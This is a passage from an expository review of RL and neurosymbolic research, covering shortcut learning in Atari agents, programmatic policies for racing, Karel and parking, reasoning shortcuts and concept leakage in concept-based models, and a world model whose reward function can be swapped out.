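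SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent in the study, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games in the human study. IMPALA had larger losses on many games and lost more than 50% on ten of those 15. It was still the stronger player overall, and its average across all the variations stayed above the level of expert human players, partly because it started so high. In Space Invaders, for example, its score fell from 11,514 to 8,252 after the researchers moved the shields by three pixels, which is still well above the expert score of 1,669 on the original game.

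The Lazy Enemy results also qualify the lesson from the original SCoBots, because IMPALA and the agents with object masks kept most of their scores with the enemy still in their inputs. They probably did not depend on it to the same extent. The shortcut is not inevitable with either pixels or object inputs, though object inputs don't reliably prevent it.

### Positions relative to the player

Later work suggests that how an object list describes positions can matter as much as whether there is a list. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) compared agents that received each object's position on the screen with agents that received its position relative to an important object, usually the player. If the player is at height 90 and the ball at 120, the relative height is 30. It is still 30 if both move up by 50 pixels, so the agent does not have to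 relearn the same response.

They tested two kinds of neural network, a transformer and a simpler multilayer perceptron, on ten games from HackAtari without further training:

| Agent | Loss with screen positions | Loss with relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 30% | 4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 62% | 7% |

A pixel-based network lost 7%. Agents given a list of objects and their screen positions were therefore less robust than an agent given only the picture, but using relative positions instead made them about as robust. These percentages cannot be compared with those of Blüml and colleagues, who used other games and a different measure.

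A person still has to choose the reference object, and a poor choice removes most of the benefit. In a simple game of tag, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times per episode with positions relative to the player, but only 0.7 times with positions relative to a randomly moving distractor. Relative positions would not have prevented the Pong shortcut, because the SCoBot's tree relied on the height of the enemy's paddle relative to the agent's own.

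### Could varied training remove the shortcut?

Someone who accepts Sutton's argument could reply that the agents needed more varied experience, not symbols. The original HackAtari experiments provide some evidence for this. Delfosse and colleagues also trained pixel-based PPO agents on Lazy Enemy, and these agents scored 18.1 there, compared with −12.6 for agents trained on ordinary Pong. The network could learn to play without following the enemy once the enemy's position no longer reliably indicated where the ball was.

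More training on ordinary Pong would be less likely to help, because the shortcut keeps working there. More varied training may not help unless it breaks the correlation the agent relies on. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Agents learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Training on an easier version of a game can also fail for other reasons. PPO agents trained on Kangaroo without enemies still scored zero, probably because they never reached the reward.

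In Lazy Enemy, the researchers already knew which correlation to break. A harder test would randomly vary many aspects of the game, without anyone first identifying the enemy as the problem, and then check whether the agent follows the ball. Such experiments are now much faster to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly and run thousands of copies at once on a GPU. A pixel-based agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour.

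When Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on 15 of these games, agents trained on the originals still lost performance on most variations, including simpler ones. The researchers propose two remedies, which they have not yet compared: randomly varying the games' rules and appearance during training, and using symbolic policies that people can inspect and repair. Random variation could remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but only if it happens to disrupt them, whereas people can repair a symbolic policy only after they find the fault.

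## Programs compared with neural networks as policies

A decision tree like the one that played Pong has no loops, so it cannot easily repeat a sequence of moves until something changes. A short computer program can do this. Several groups have trained agents whose policies are programs and reported that the programs transfer to new tasks better than neural networks do. A 2025 re-examination found that much of this advantage disappeared once the networks had a more suitable reward or input.

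### From a small language to a racing controller

A programmatic policy is a program that takes an agent's observations and returns an action. To produce one automatically, researchers need a small programming language, a way to search the programs it allows, and a way to fit the numbers in them. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, did this for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their method, NDPS, works as follows:

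1. The researchers write a sketch, which is a grammar that restricts the form of the program. The TORCS sketch allows if-then-else conditions that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering device for keeping a quantity near a target.
2. A reinforcement learning method called DDPG trains a neural network to drive.
3. NDPS lists program templates that fit the sketch, shortest first, with blanks in place of the numbers.
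4. An optimiser fills in the blanks so that the program's actions come as close as possible to the network's.
5. The best program drives a lap. NDPS records what the network would have done in each situation along the way, adds these examples to its data, and searches again.

The fifth step is needed because an unfinished program may steer towards a wall, a situation the network never gets into. Without this step, or without the sketch, a 12-hour search found no program that could complete the race.

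The program that NDPS found for the accelerator on a track called Aalborg fits on two lines. In plainer notation:

> IF the car's position is between −0.001 and 0.001, THEN target = 0.44, ELSE target = 0.40
>
> acceleration = 3.97 × (target − latest engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps between target and engine speed) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − latest engine speed)

Position is the distance from the centre line, on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1, and engine speed runs from 0 to 1. The first line sets a slightly higher target when the car is very close to the middle of the track. In the second line, the first term pushes the engine speed towards the target, the second term corrects persistent error, and the third resists sudden changes.

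Suppose the last five readings of engine speed were all 0.42. On the centre line, the terms are 0.079, 0.001 and 0, so the car accelerates gently. Away from the centre line, the first two terms are −0.079 and −0.001, so the car eases off. If the engine speed had just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the third term would be −0.49 and would outweigh the others in both cases.

A reader can also see that the first condition covers a very narrow band, so the lower target probably applies most of the time. Verma and colleagues' results fit this reading. On the easier of their two training tracks, programs without conditions took 61.60 seconds per lap, and programs with them took 61.56. On Aalborg, the conditions saved about six seconds out of 165.

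The program faithfully describes how the car accelerates, and it uses only two of the 29 available sensors. But it does not show why the target is 0.44 or why the last multiplier is 48.79. The optimiser set those numbers to imitate a neural network, so the reasons for them are no easier to find than the reasons behind MYCIN's rules.

### The claim that programs transfer better

Verma and colleagues then ran the programs and the DDPG networks on tracks neither had trained on. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, or the distance at which the car crashed.

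| Trained on | Driven on | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | G-Track-1 | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| G-Track-1 | G-Track-2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:41 |
| G-Track-1 | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:52 |
| Aalborg | Aalborg | 1:50 | 2:39 |
| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:17 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:20 |

The networks were faster on the tracks they had trained on and crashed on all the others, while the programs finished every race.

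A larger test gave a less clear-cut result. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) introduced PROPEL in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*. The method starts with a slow hand-written controller, then repeatedly trains a neural network to correct the current program and searches for a new program that imitates the two combined. They trained programs and networks on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, with 25 runs each. Programs finished at least half their runs on 10 of the 20 pairs of training and test tracks, and networks did so on 2. But eight of the networks' 18 failures came after training on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, where most of the networks had never learned to finish a lap. Without those two training tracks, programs succeeded on 5 of 12 pairs and networks on 2.

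Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, made a similar claim for Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. The agent's programs can use loops, conditions and five perceptions, such as whether the square in front is clear. For example, one task rewards the agent for adding a marker wherever it finds one, and a suitable program might be:

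> WHILE the front is clear: IF a marker is here, THEN put down a marker; move

The LEAPS system first trains a network on 35,000 random programs to turn each program into a list of numbers and back, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar numbers. For a new task, LEAPS tries programs from different parts of this space of numbers and concentrates its search around those that earn the most reward. On the tasks of climbing stairs and escaping a maze, its programs scored a perfect 1.00 on both small grids and grids of 100 by 100 squares. The neural networks scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on the large grids.

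One of those network results does not measure transfer. A network that sees the whole grid cannot take a larger one as input, so Trivedi and colleagues trained it from scratch on the large grids. The other network received the same five perceptions as the programs. Its score fell from 1.00 to 0.04 in the maze, which is a failure to transfer, but on the stairs it had scored only 0.13 before transfer.

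In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) studied tasks that require repeating a behaviour more often than in training. Their policies are state machines, which consist of a few modes, each with its own action, and conditions for switching between them. To leave a tight parking space, one of these policies works as follows:

1. Drive forwards and to the left until the car in front is within 0.31 units.
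2. Drive backwards and to the right until the car behind is within 0.33 units, then return to step 1.
3. Once the car is far enough out, drive forwards and to the right until it is parallel to the lane.

In a smaller space, the policy only has to repeat the first two steps more times. Inala and colleagues reported that such policies worked in spaces smaller than any in training, whereas neural networks did not.

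### Racing with a different reward

These comparisons varied other factors besides the form of the policy. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited all three settings in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* to find out what else could explain the results.

In TORCS, they suspected that the programs survived on new tracks because they drove more slowly. The reward at each moment was

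β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original reward had β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues changed this to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable. For a car that points straight ahead at a distance of 0.6 from the centre line, the original reward is 0.4V, so driving faster earns more. The new reward is −0.1V, so driving faster costs more.

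Of 30 networks trained with the cautious reward, 13 learned to complete G-Track-1, and of those, 76% also completed G-Track-2 and 69% completed E-Road. Four of 15 networks learned to complete Aalborg, and all four completed both test tracks. Caution made the networks slower on their training tracks, but they were sometimes faster than the programs. On Ruudskogen they averaged 2:46, compared with the program's 3:19.

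This experiment isolates the effect of the objective imperfectly. The networks still received readings from 29 sensors and nobody gave them rules, but Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for the original reward from the 2018 paper instead of training those networks again, so other differences in training could have contributed. PROPEL's hand-written starting controller is further evidence that driving slowly is safer, since it took 313 seconds to lap G-Track but never crashed on any of the five tracks.

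The networks' low success rate in training is a drawback, as 17 of the 30 never learned the first track. NDPS has the same problem because it needs a trained network to imitate. In the 2019 tests, NDPS crashed in the same share of runs as DDPG on every track, up to 92% on Alpine-2. PROPEL avoided most of these crashes, but only when it started from the hand-written controller. Rajabpour and colleagues also suspect that programs would crash on new tracks if the search found faster programs, but they did not test this.

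### Karel with a simpler network

In Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local view as the programs, plus its last action. The last action matters because an agent on a staircase can have the same surroundings on the way up as on the way down. A program can tell the two apart by how far it has got in its loop. The earlier network with the local view had an LSTM, a component that has to learn what to remember. The table gives average scores on the large grids after training on small ones.

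| Task | LEAPS program | Local view, LSTM | Local view, last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape the maze | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from each corner | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Collect markers from every square | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and did far better on two others. A local view helps because an agent then encounters few unfamiliar observations in a larger grid. For example, an agent can follow the right-hand wall in a maze of any size. The encoding likewise determined which boards were new to an agent in the Game of Hidden Rules.

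The last task shows the limit of this. The simple network scored 0.59 on small grids, so most of what it had learned was useless on the large ones. The programs did no better, falling from 0.45 to zero. On the task with four corners, by contrast, the LSTM network had scored 0.36 on small grids and 0.37 on large ones, so its problem was learning the task rather than transferring what it had learned.

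The information given to the network explains only part of the improvement. The LSTM network already had the programs' perceptions, so the gain over it came from the simpler design, the explicit last action, or better training. Rajabpour and colleagues chose their settings after an extensive search and, where possible, trained the agent from every combination of start and goal positions. Their experiment shows that a policy does not have to be a program to transfer to large grids, but it does not separate the effects of these changes.

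### Parking and a sparse maze

Neither form was reliable in Parking. During training, the distance between the two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units, and in the test it was 11 to 12. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks and tried each from 100 starting positions:

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training distances | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Average success, test distances | 0.16 | 0.18 |
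| Solved every training start | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved every test start | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The two forms have about the same average test success. The last two rows favour programs, because both state machines that fully learned the task also passed the whole test, while none of the six networks that fully learned it passed. This is the study's best evidence that the form of a policy affects transfer, but it depends on only two state machines. With so few successes, a user would have to train about 15 state machines to get one that works.

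Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better benchmarks should require computations that neural networks struggle to learn. Their example is a sparse maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works. A system called FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and the best ones serve as the basis for new proposals, wrote a policy in Python. (Language models can write world models in a similar way.) After 21 rounds, it had found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for shortest paths:

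1. Put the starting square in a queue.
2. Take the first square from the queue. If it is the goal, return the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise, add each neighbouring square that is free and not yet visited to the end of the queue, along with the path to it.
4. Go back to step 2.

The queue holds all squares one step away before any that are two steps away, so the first path to reach the goal is a shortest one. The program scored 1.00 on the 20-by-20 mazes used to develop it and on 100-by-100 mazes. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on the smaller mazes and 0.11 on the larger ones.

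This comparison is much less controlled than the others. The program read the positions of all the walls and the goal from the simulator, so it could plan a route square by square on a map before the agent moved. The instructions to the language model explained how to look up these positions. According to the paper's description, the network could sense only its immediate surroundings. The program's result also comes from a single run, while the network's is an average over 30. Because the network failed on the small mazes too, its score on the large ones is weak evidence about transfer.

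The result shows that a program can express a method that works on a map of any size. To isolate the effect of form, an experiment would have to give the network the full map or restrict the program to the local view. With only the local view, breadth-first search would not work as written, because an agent that has to walk cannot jump between distant squares in the queue.

### Proof and transfer

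Another possible advantage of programs is that people can sometimes prove things about them. For one PROPEL program, Verma and colleagues proved a limit on how abruptly the accelerator can change. The program has the same structure as the one above, with targets of 0.45 and 0.39 and a central band from −0.011 to 0.011. If the last few changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.003, the acceleration changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next.

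Z3, a program that checks logical and arithmetic constraints, completed the proof in 0.49 seconds. A solver like this can prove such a statement by looking for a counterexample, a set of sensor readings that meets the condition but breaks the limit. If none exists, the statement is true for all readings. A person could also check this statement by hand. Switching between the two targets changes the first term by 3.54 × 0.06 = 0.21, and the third term can change by at most 53.39 × 0.003 = 0.16. The remaining contributions are small, so the total stays well below 0.63.

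The proof covers every track, including any on which the car crashes, because it concerns only how smoothly the accelerator moves. To prove that the car stays on the road, the researchers would also need a mathematical model of the car and the track. Verma and colleagues proved in 2018 that another program keeps acceleration between −54.53 and 53.03, but they described such bounds as "not very useful" in TORCS, since the simulator cuts off extreme values.

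Transfer tests have the opposite limitation. They show that a car finished particular races but do not rule out a crash from a slightly different start. A policy can therefore pass either kind of check and fail the other.

Programs' advantage in verification depends on size as well as form. The DDPG network in the 2018 study had three layers of 600 units, plus some smaller ones. Researchers had tested a leading verification tool of the time only on networks up to 300 units wide. The Karel network that transferred so well had just 32 units in the hidden layer that chose its actions. Such tools might be able to verify a network that small, although Rajabpour and colleagues did not try.

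### When a program is too long to follow

The sketch that Verma and colleagues used does not guarantee readable programs, although they called their programs readable by construction and remarked that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment. It allows a condition to compare a weighted sum of all the sensors with zero, which is essentially what a single unit in a neural network computes. The published programs are easy to read mainly because the search favoured short ones. It allowed at most five nested conditions, and when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, it kept the one with fewer conditions.

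A program's length matters more for some questions than for others. A person can find out why the car braked at a particular moment by following one path through the program, but they may have to consider every path to find out whether the car could ever do something dangerous. Five levels of nested conditions produce up to 32 paths, and ten levels up to 1,024. A tool like Z3 may still find the answer when there are too many paths for a person to check.

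The other methods also worked with small programs. The random programs that LEAPS learned from had at most 44 tokens, or basic symbols, and 18 on average. Trivedi and colleagues wrote a program by hand for collecting markers from every square. It was longer and more complex than most of the random programs, which they think is why LEAPS did poorly on that task. Inala and colleagues never needed more than four modes, and they warn that the number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of modes. In both cases, the search becomes harder as programs grow, perhaps before the programs become harder to read.

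There is some direct evidence that people can use these short programs. Trivedi and colleagues asked people with basic programming knowledge to improve LEAPS programs that had performed poorly on three tasks. Three edits raised the reward by an average of 97%, and five edits raised it by 125%. The test was small, and the paper's acknowledgements thank only three people for taking part. It still goes further than asking whether a program looks readable, because the participants had to understand the program well enough to repair it.

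Counting lines or tokens can also overstate how hard a program is to understand. The maze program is longer than the racing controller, but a programmer will recognise it as breadth-first search and know that it finds a path whenever one exists. They can even see that the published code fails to mark the starting square as visited, and that this mistake causes only one unnecessary visit. No similarly familiar idea explains the racing controller's 48.79, so a reader can calculate what the controller will do at any moment but still has to run it to find out whether it can drive.

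## Fixed rules over learned concepts

The racing programs read the car's position and engine speed from a simulator, so it was clear what those terms referred to. A program that works from camera images needs another source for its terms. In a common type of neurosymbolic system, a neural network supplies concepts such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and fixed rules written by people derive the answer from those concepts. Training changes only the network.

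Labelling every concept in every training image takes a lot of work, so developers usually supply only the final answers and use the rules to train the network to recognize the concepts. In MNIST-Addition, a standard test, the system receives pictures of two handwritten digits, along with their sum, but no label for either digit. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this type, calculates the probability of a sum by adding up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce it. Training then makes the correct sum more probable. If training succeeds, the network learns to read individual digits, and people can reuse it with a new rule, such as multiplication.

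The network can also settle on the wrong concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution p_θ(C | X) for which

L(p_θ, D, K) = max_θ′ L(p_θ′, D, K) and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X).

Here X is the input, C the network's concepts, G the true concepts, D the training data and K the rules. L is the average log-probability of the correct answers. The first condition means that no other weights would fit the training answers better. The second means that the network's concepts still differ from the true ones. More training cannot fix this, because there is no error left to reduce.

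### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that follows one rule:

> IF there is a pedestrian OR a red light, THEN stop.

Suppose the network has the two concepts the wrong way round. It outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights.

| Scene | Network's concepts | Car's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
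| Clear road | neither | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | stop |
| Red light only | pedestrian | stop | stop |
| Both | both | stop | stop |

The car is right every time. The table covers every combination, so a larger dataset would not expose the swap either. Now somebody installs the same network in an ambulance and adds an exception:

> IF there is an emergency AND no pedestrian, THEN go.

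| Scene in an emergency | Network's concepts | Ambulance's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | red light | go | stop |
| Red light only | pedestrian | stop | go |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian and waits at an empty crossing. Both rules are correct, and the program applies them correctly. The fault was in the network from the start, but it had no effect until a task depended on the difference.

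The swap also makes the car's explanations misleading. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in a later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that a car that stopped for a pedestrian would give a red light as its reason. The explanation correctly identifies which rule fired and which symbol triggered it, but the symbol has the wrong meaning. Formal proofs have the same weakness, since a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true would actually show that it stops at red lights.

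### Counting the possible meanings

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules and the training data, and for small problems it is easy to calculate. Let α be a map from the true concepts g to the network's concepts c, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into answers. Marconato and colleagues count the maps that never give a wrong answer in training:

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

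For the car, "clear road" has to map to "neither", because no other output leads to "go". Each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three outputs that lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one has the intended meaning and 26 are shortcuts.

Training on a second task removes many of these shortcuts. Suppose the same network must also serve an ambulance, which in an emergency stops only for pedestrians. "Red light only" now has one possible output, because only that output means "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance. The two scenes with a pedestrian can each map to "pedestrian" or "both", so 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps remain. One is correct, and the other three are shortcuts that get the light wrong only when a pedestrian is present, which never affects either vehicle.

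The network's design can also rule out shortcuts. If the "pedestrian" output could depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" output only on lights, only the intended map would remain. Researchers call this property disentanglement. It is easy to achieve when the input is two pictures of digits, since the same network can process each picture separately. It is harder in a street scene, where separating the pedestrian from the light is already a large part of the recognition problem.

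### Right answers from wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues tested how often shortcuts occur in practice. They compared DeepProbLog with two other systems, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which penalise a network during training for outputs that break the rules. On MNIST-Addition with every combination of digits, they collected 30 models of each type that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of each type had learned shortcuts. None of the models learned shortcuts when the researchers changed the design so that each digit's concept depended only on that digit.

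That was not enough once the training data left out some combinations. Four sums from a related experiment by some of the same researchers show why:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

A network that reads each digit separately could still misread pictures of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. All four sums are still correct: 5 + 1 = 6, 7 + 3 = 10, 9 + 1 = 10 and 9 + 3 = 12.

MNIST-EvenOdd has the same kind of gap. Its training set contains 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both false alarms and missed cases and run from 0 to 100.

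| Task and system | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so concept scores near zero indicate that the networks had systematically exchanged the digits' meanings, as in the four sums above. In the driving task, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the answer score by three. A developer who compared the versions with and without labels only on their answers would choose the one with the worse concepts.

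Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, explain why correct answers cannot reveal that a network has learned the wrong concepts. Nine pairs of digits, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), add up to 10. A network could give the correct pair a probability of 0.9, give a wrong pair such as (8, 2) the same probability, or give each of the nine pairs 0.1. The probability of "10" is 0.9 in all three cases, so training on the sum does not favour the correct pair. Testing on new pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because the wrong concepts still produce the right sums. Finding the fault requires checking the concepts against labelled examples or setting a task on which the wrong concepts lead to wrong answers.

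### What further supervision does

If people label every concept in every possible combination, only the intended map remains. Marconato and colleagues also tried remedies that need less labeling on MNIST-EvenOdd. One requires a second network to redraw the picture from the concepts, which discourages the first network from giving two digits the same name. It cannot rule out reading 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, since every digit still has its own name. Another encourages the first network to use all its concepts equally often.

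None of these remedies solved the problem alone, and neither did adding concept labels. Combining the labels with the equal-use penalty raised the concept score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 41.5 for Semantic Loss. Semantic Loss has an extra neural layer that predicts the answer, which probably makes it better able to compensate for wrong concepts.

Adding a second task worked better where one was available. In another experiment, the systems saw three pairs of digits and had to predict their sum, their product or both. All three systems had concept scores of about zero with sums alone, between 38 and 78 with products alone, and above 98 with both. This remedy needs no concept labels, but it requires a second task that uses the same concepts and separates the ones that the systems confuse on the first task.

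Even one labelled picture per concept can make a large difference. Soft-PNet, proposed by Galván-López and colleagues, lists digit pairs that fit the given sum and favours those whose digits look most like the labelled pictures. It read 96% of digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the possible pairs without labelled pictures. Another earlier method that also used one labelled picture per digit did about as well, so the labels probably account for most of the gain. However, Soft-PNet trains faster and does not need a new training objective for each task.

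### Concepts across successive tasks

Explicit rules do not fade with further training, unlike the agents' knowledge in the Game of Hidden Rules, but the network that supplies the rules' concepts can still forget. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) trained systems on a series of tasks to see how well the systems kept earlier knowledge.

The first experiment used nine addition tasks that were free of shortcuts, with larger digits appearing in the later ones. DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition but no concept labels. It was compared with a neural model that had to learn the rule but was given concept labels for 10% of the examples. Both replayed stored examples from earlier tasks while learning new ones. With one standard replay method, DeepProbLog's final accuracy across all the tasks was 68%, compared with 19% for the neural model. The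 two had similar accuracy when trained on all the tasks at once, so the fixed rule mainly helped the system retain what it had learned from earlier tasks.

Shortcuts removed much of this benefit in another test, in which the system had to judge whether two objects had the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks introduced two new colours and two new shapes. Suppose the first task has grey and red objects and the second has green and blue ones. A network can label green objects "grey" and blue ones "red" and still answer every question in both tasks correctly, but it will wrongly judge a grey object and a green one to be the same colour.

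Systems without concept labels were right only about 25% of the time on new combinations of familiar objects, and about 10% of the time on a similar test with digits. Adding concept labels to the standard replay method barely helped. The network learned the right concepts for one task and then corrupted them while training on the next, because replaying old answers does not protect the concepts behind them.

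The researchers' method, COOL, also stores the concept probabilities that the network gave for old examples, and penalises the network if those probabilities change. This raised accuracy on new combinations by about 60 percentage points for the objects and 40 for the digits. Labels for 1% of the training set, or about 12 examples per task for the objects, were enough for COOL to do much better than the standard method.

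### When the system also learns the rules

So far, people have supplied correct rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn the rules along with the concepts. In these systems, errors in the rules and errors in the concepts can cancel out.

Their example is to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training set contains every type of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, and then subtract the second from the first:

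| Pair | Calculation | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0 − 0 = 0 | even | even |
| Odd, odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | even | even |
| Odd, even | 1 − 0 = 1 | odd | odd |
| Even, odd (test only) | 0 − 1 = −1 | not odd | odd |

The learned rule is simple and readable, but it has nothing to do with addition. Bortolotti and colleagues calculate that with digits from 0 to 4, the parity task has 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the system also learns the rule.

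They trained a neural model on this set and tested it on the missing pairs. The scores are again F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Labels during training | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99 | 1 |
| Answers and examples of the correct rule | 99 | 1 |
| Answers and concepts | 97 | 40 |
| All three | 97 | 97 |

Examples of the correct rule did not help while the concepts were wrong. Correct concepts were not enough to recover the rule either. Even with all three kinds of labels, the learned rule scored only 69 on the missing pairs when given the true digits, and the score varied widely between runs. Several remedies that had worked with fixed rules did little for these systems. Training the network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image stopped it from merging different digits into one concept, but did not give the concepts the right meanings.

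### Correct concepts that carry extra information

Even when a network recognises all its concepts correctly, those concepts can give people a false picture of how the system reaches its answers. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts from the input and then predict the answer from those concepts, usually with a learned final layer. The answer is supposed to depend only on the concepts, but many of these models pass on probabilities (soft concepts) instead of yes-or-no values (hard concepts). The probabilities can contain information about the input that the concepts themselves do not, an effect researchers call leakage.

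*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an earlier demonstration in which a model has to separate odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The correct value of both concepts is "no" for an 8 and for a 9, so they don't distinguish the two digits. But the network might give the 8 a 2% chance of being a 3 and the 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, because their shapes are slightly similar. The final layer can learn to use such differences to classify the digits.

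*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft ones, and H the remaining uncertainty. Suppose half of the pictures that are neither a 3 nor a 4 are odd. For those pictures, the hard concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If the soft concepts make one answer 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so 0.53 bits have leaked.

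*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports leakage in networks that learned their concepts before seeing the task, even for concepts irrelevant to the task. A person could therefore check every concept against labelled images, find no mistakes, and still misunderstand why the model gives its answers.

Hard concepts prevent leakage if the network learns them separately from the task, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains. But restricting a model to its bottleneck can make its answers much less accurate, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). The list of concepts may omit something the task requires, just as the table of objects in the grid room had no column for the teeth of the key. Leakage lets the model compensate for the omission, but the named concepts then explain only part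 of its answer.

Correcting a concept by hand can reveal leakage. If the model used only the concept's meaning, replacing a wrong value with the right one should improve its answers. If the answers get worse, the correction has probably removed leaked information, as *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes. That paper's training penalty reduced one measure of leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, so most of it remained. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts so that they lose their meaning. Without leakage, accuracy on ten image classes should then fall to chance, or 10%. The paper's own model passed its leakage tests, while an existing model that learns without concept labels leaked strongly.

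A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a model called ECBM had almost no leakage, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### A world model with a replaceable reward

The ambulance needed a new rule for the same concepts. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) built a reinforcement learning system for cases like this, where the goal changes but the world works as before.

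The starting point was DreamerV3, a neural method that learns to predict an agent's observations and rewards, then trains a policy on imagined experience. It predicts the reward from an internal state made up of learned features. Nobody can edit this prediction when the goal changes, so DreamerV3 has to learn a new one from examples.

Tamassia and colleagues added a small network that predicts named properties from the internal state, such as the agent's coordinates. An explicit function then computes the reward from these properties and nothing else:

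p(r | z, h) = Σ_s p(r | s) × p(s | z, h)

The internal state consists of z and h, s stands for the named properties, and r is the reward. The network learns p(s | z, h). The user writes p(r | s) and can replace it at any time.

Suppose the goal is the square in column 7, row 7. For some imagined state, the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in column 7 and 0.8 that it is in row 7, so the probability of a reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The user then moves the goal to column 2, row 3. If the network gives probabilities of 0.05 for column 2 and 0.1 for row 3 in the same state, the probability of a reward becomes 0.005. The network's predictions for that state stay the same, but the reward is now calculated from different ones.

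Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in the two coordinates are independent. Suppose the agent is at either (7, 2) or (2, 7), and the network cannot distinguish between them. Each coordinate then has a 50% chance of being 7, so the formula gives a 25% chance that the agent is at (7, 7), when it should give zero.

A person can read exactly why the model predicts a reward in a given state. But learned features still encode how the agent moves from one state to the next, so this part of the model is no easier to inspect than in DreamerV3.

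### How well the new goals worked

The researchers used two flat four-room grids, two first-person 3D versions, and a version of Sokoban. In the room environments, the agent trained to reach the centre of the top-right room and then had to reach the centre of the bottom-left one. In Sokoban, the boxes had new target squares after training.

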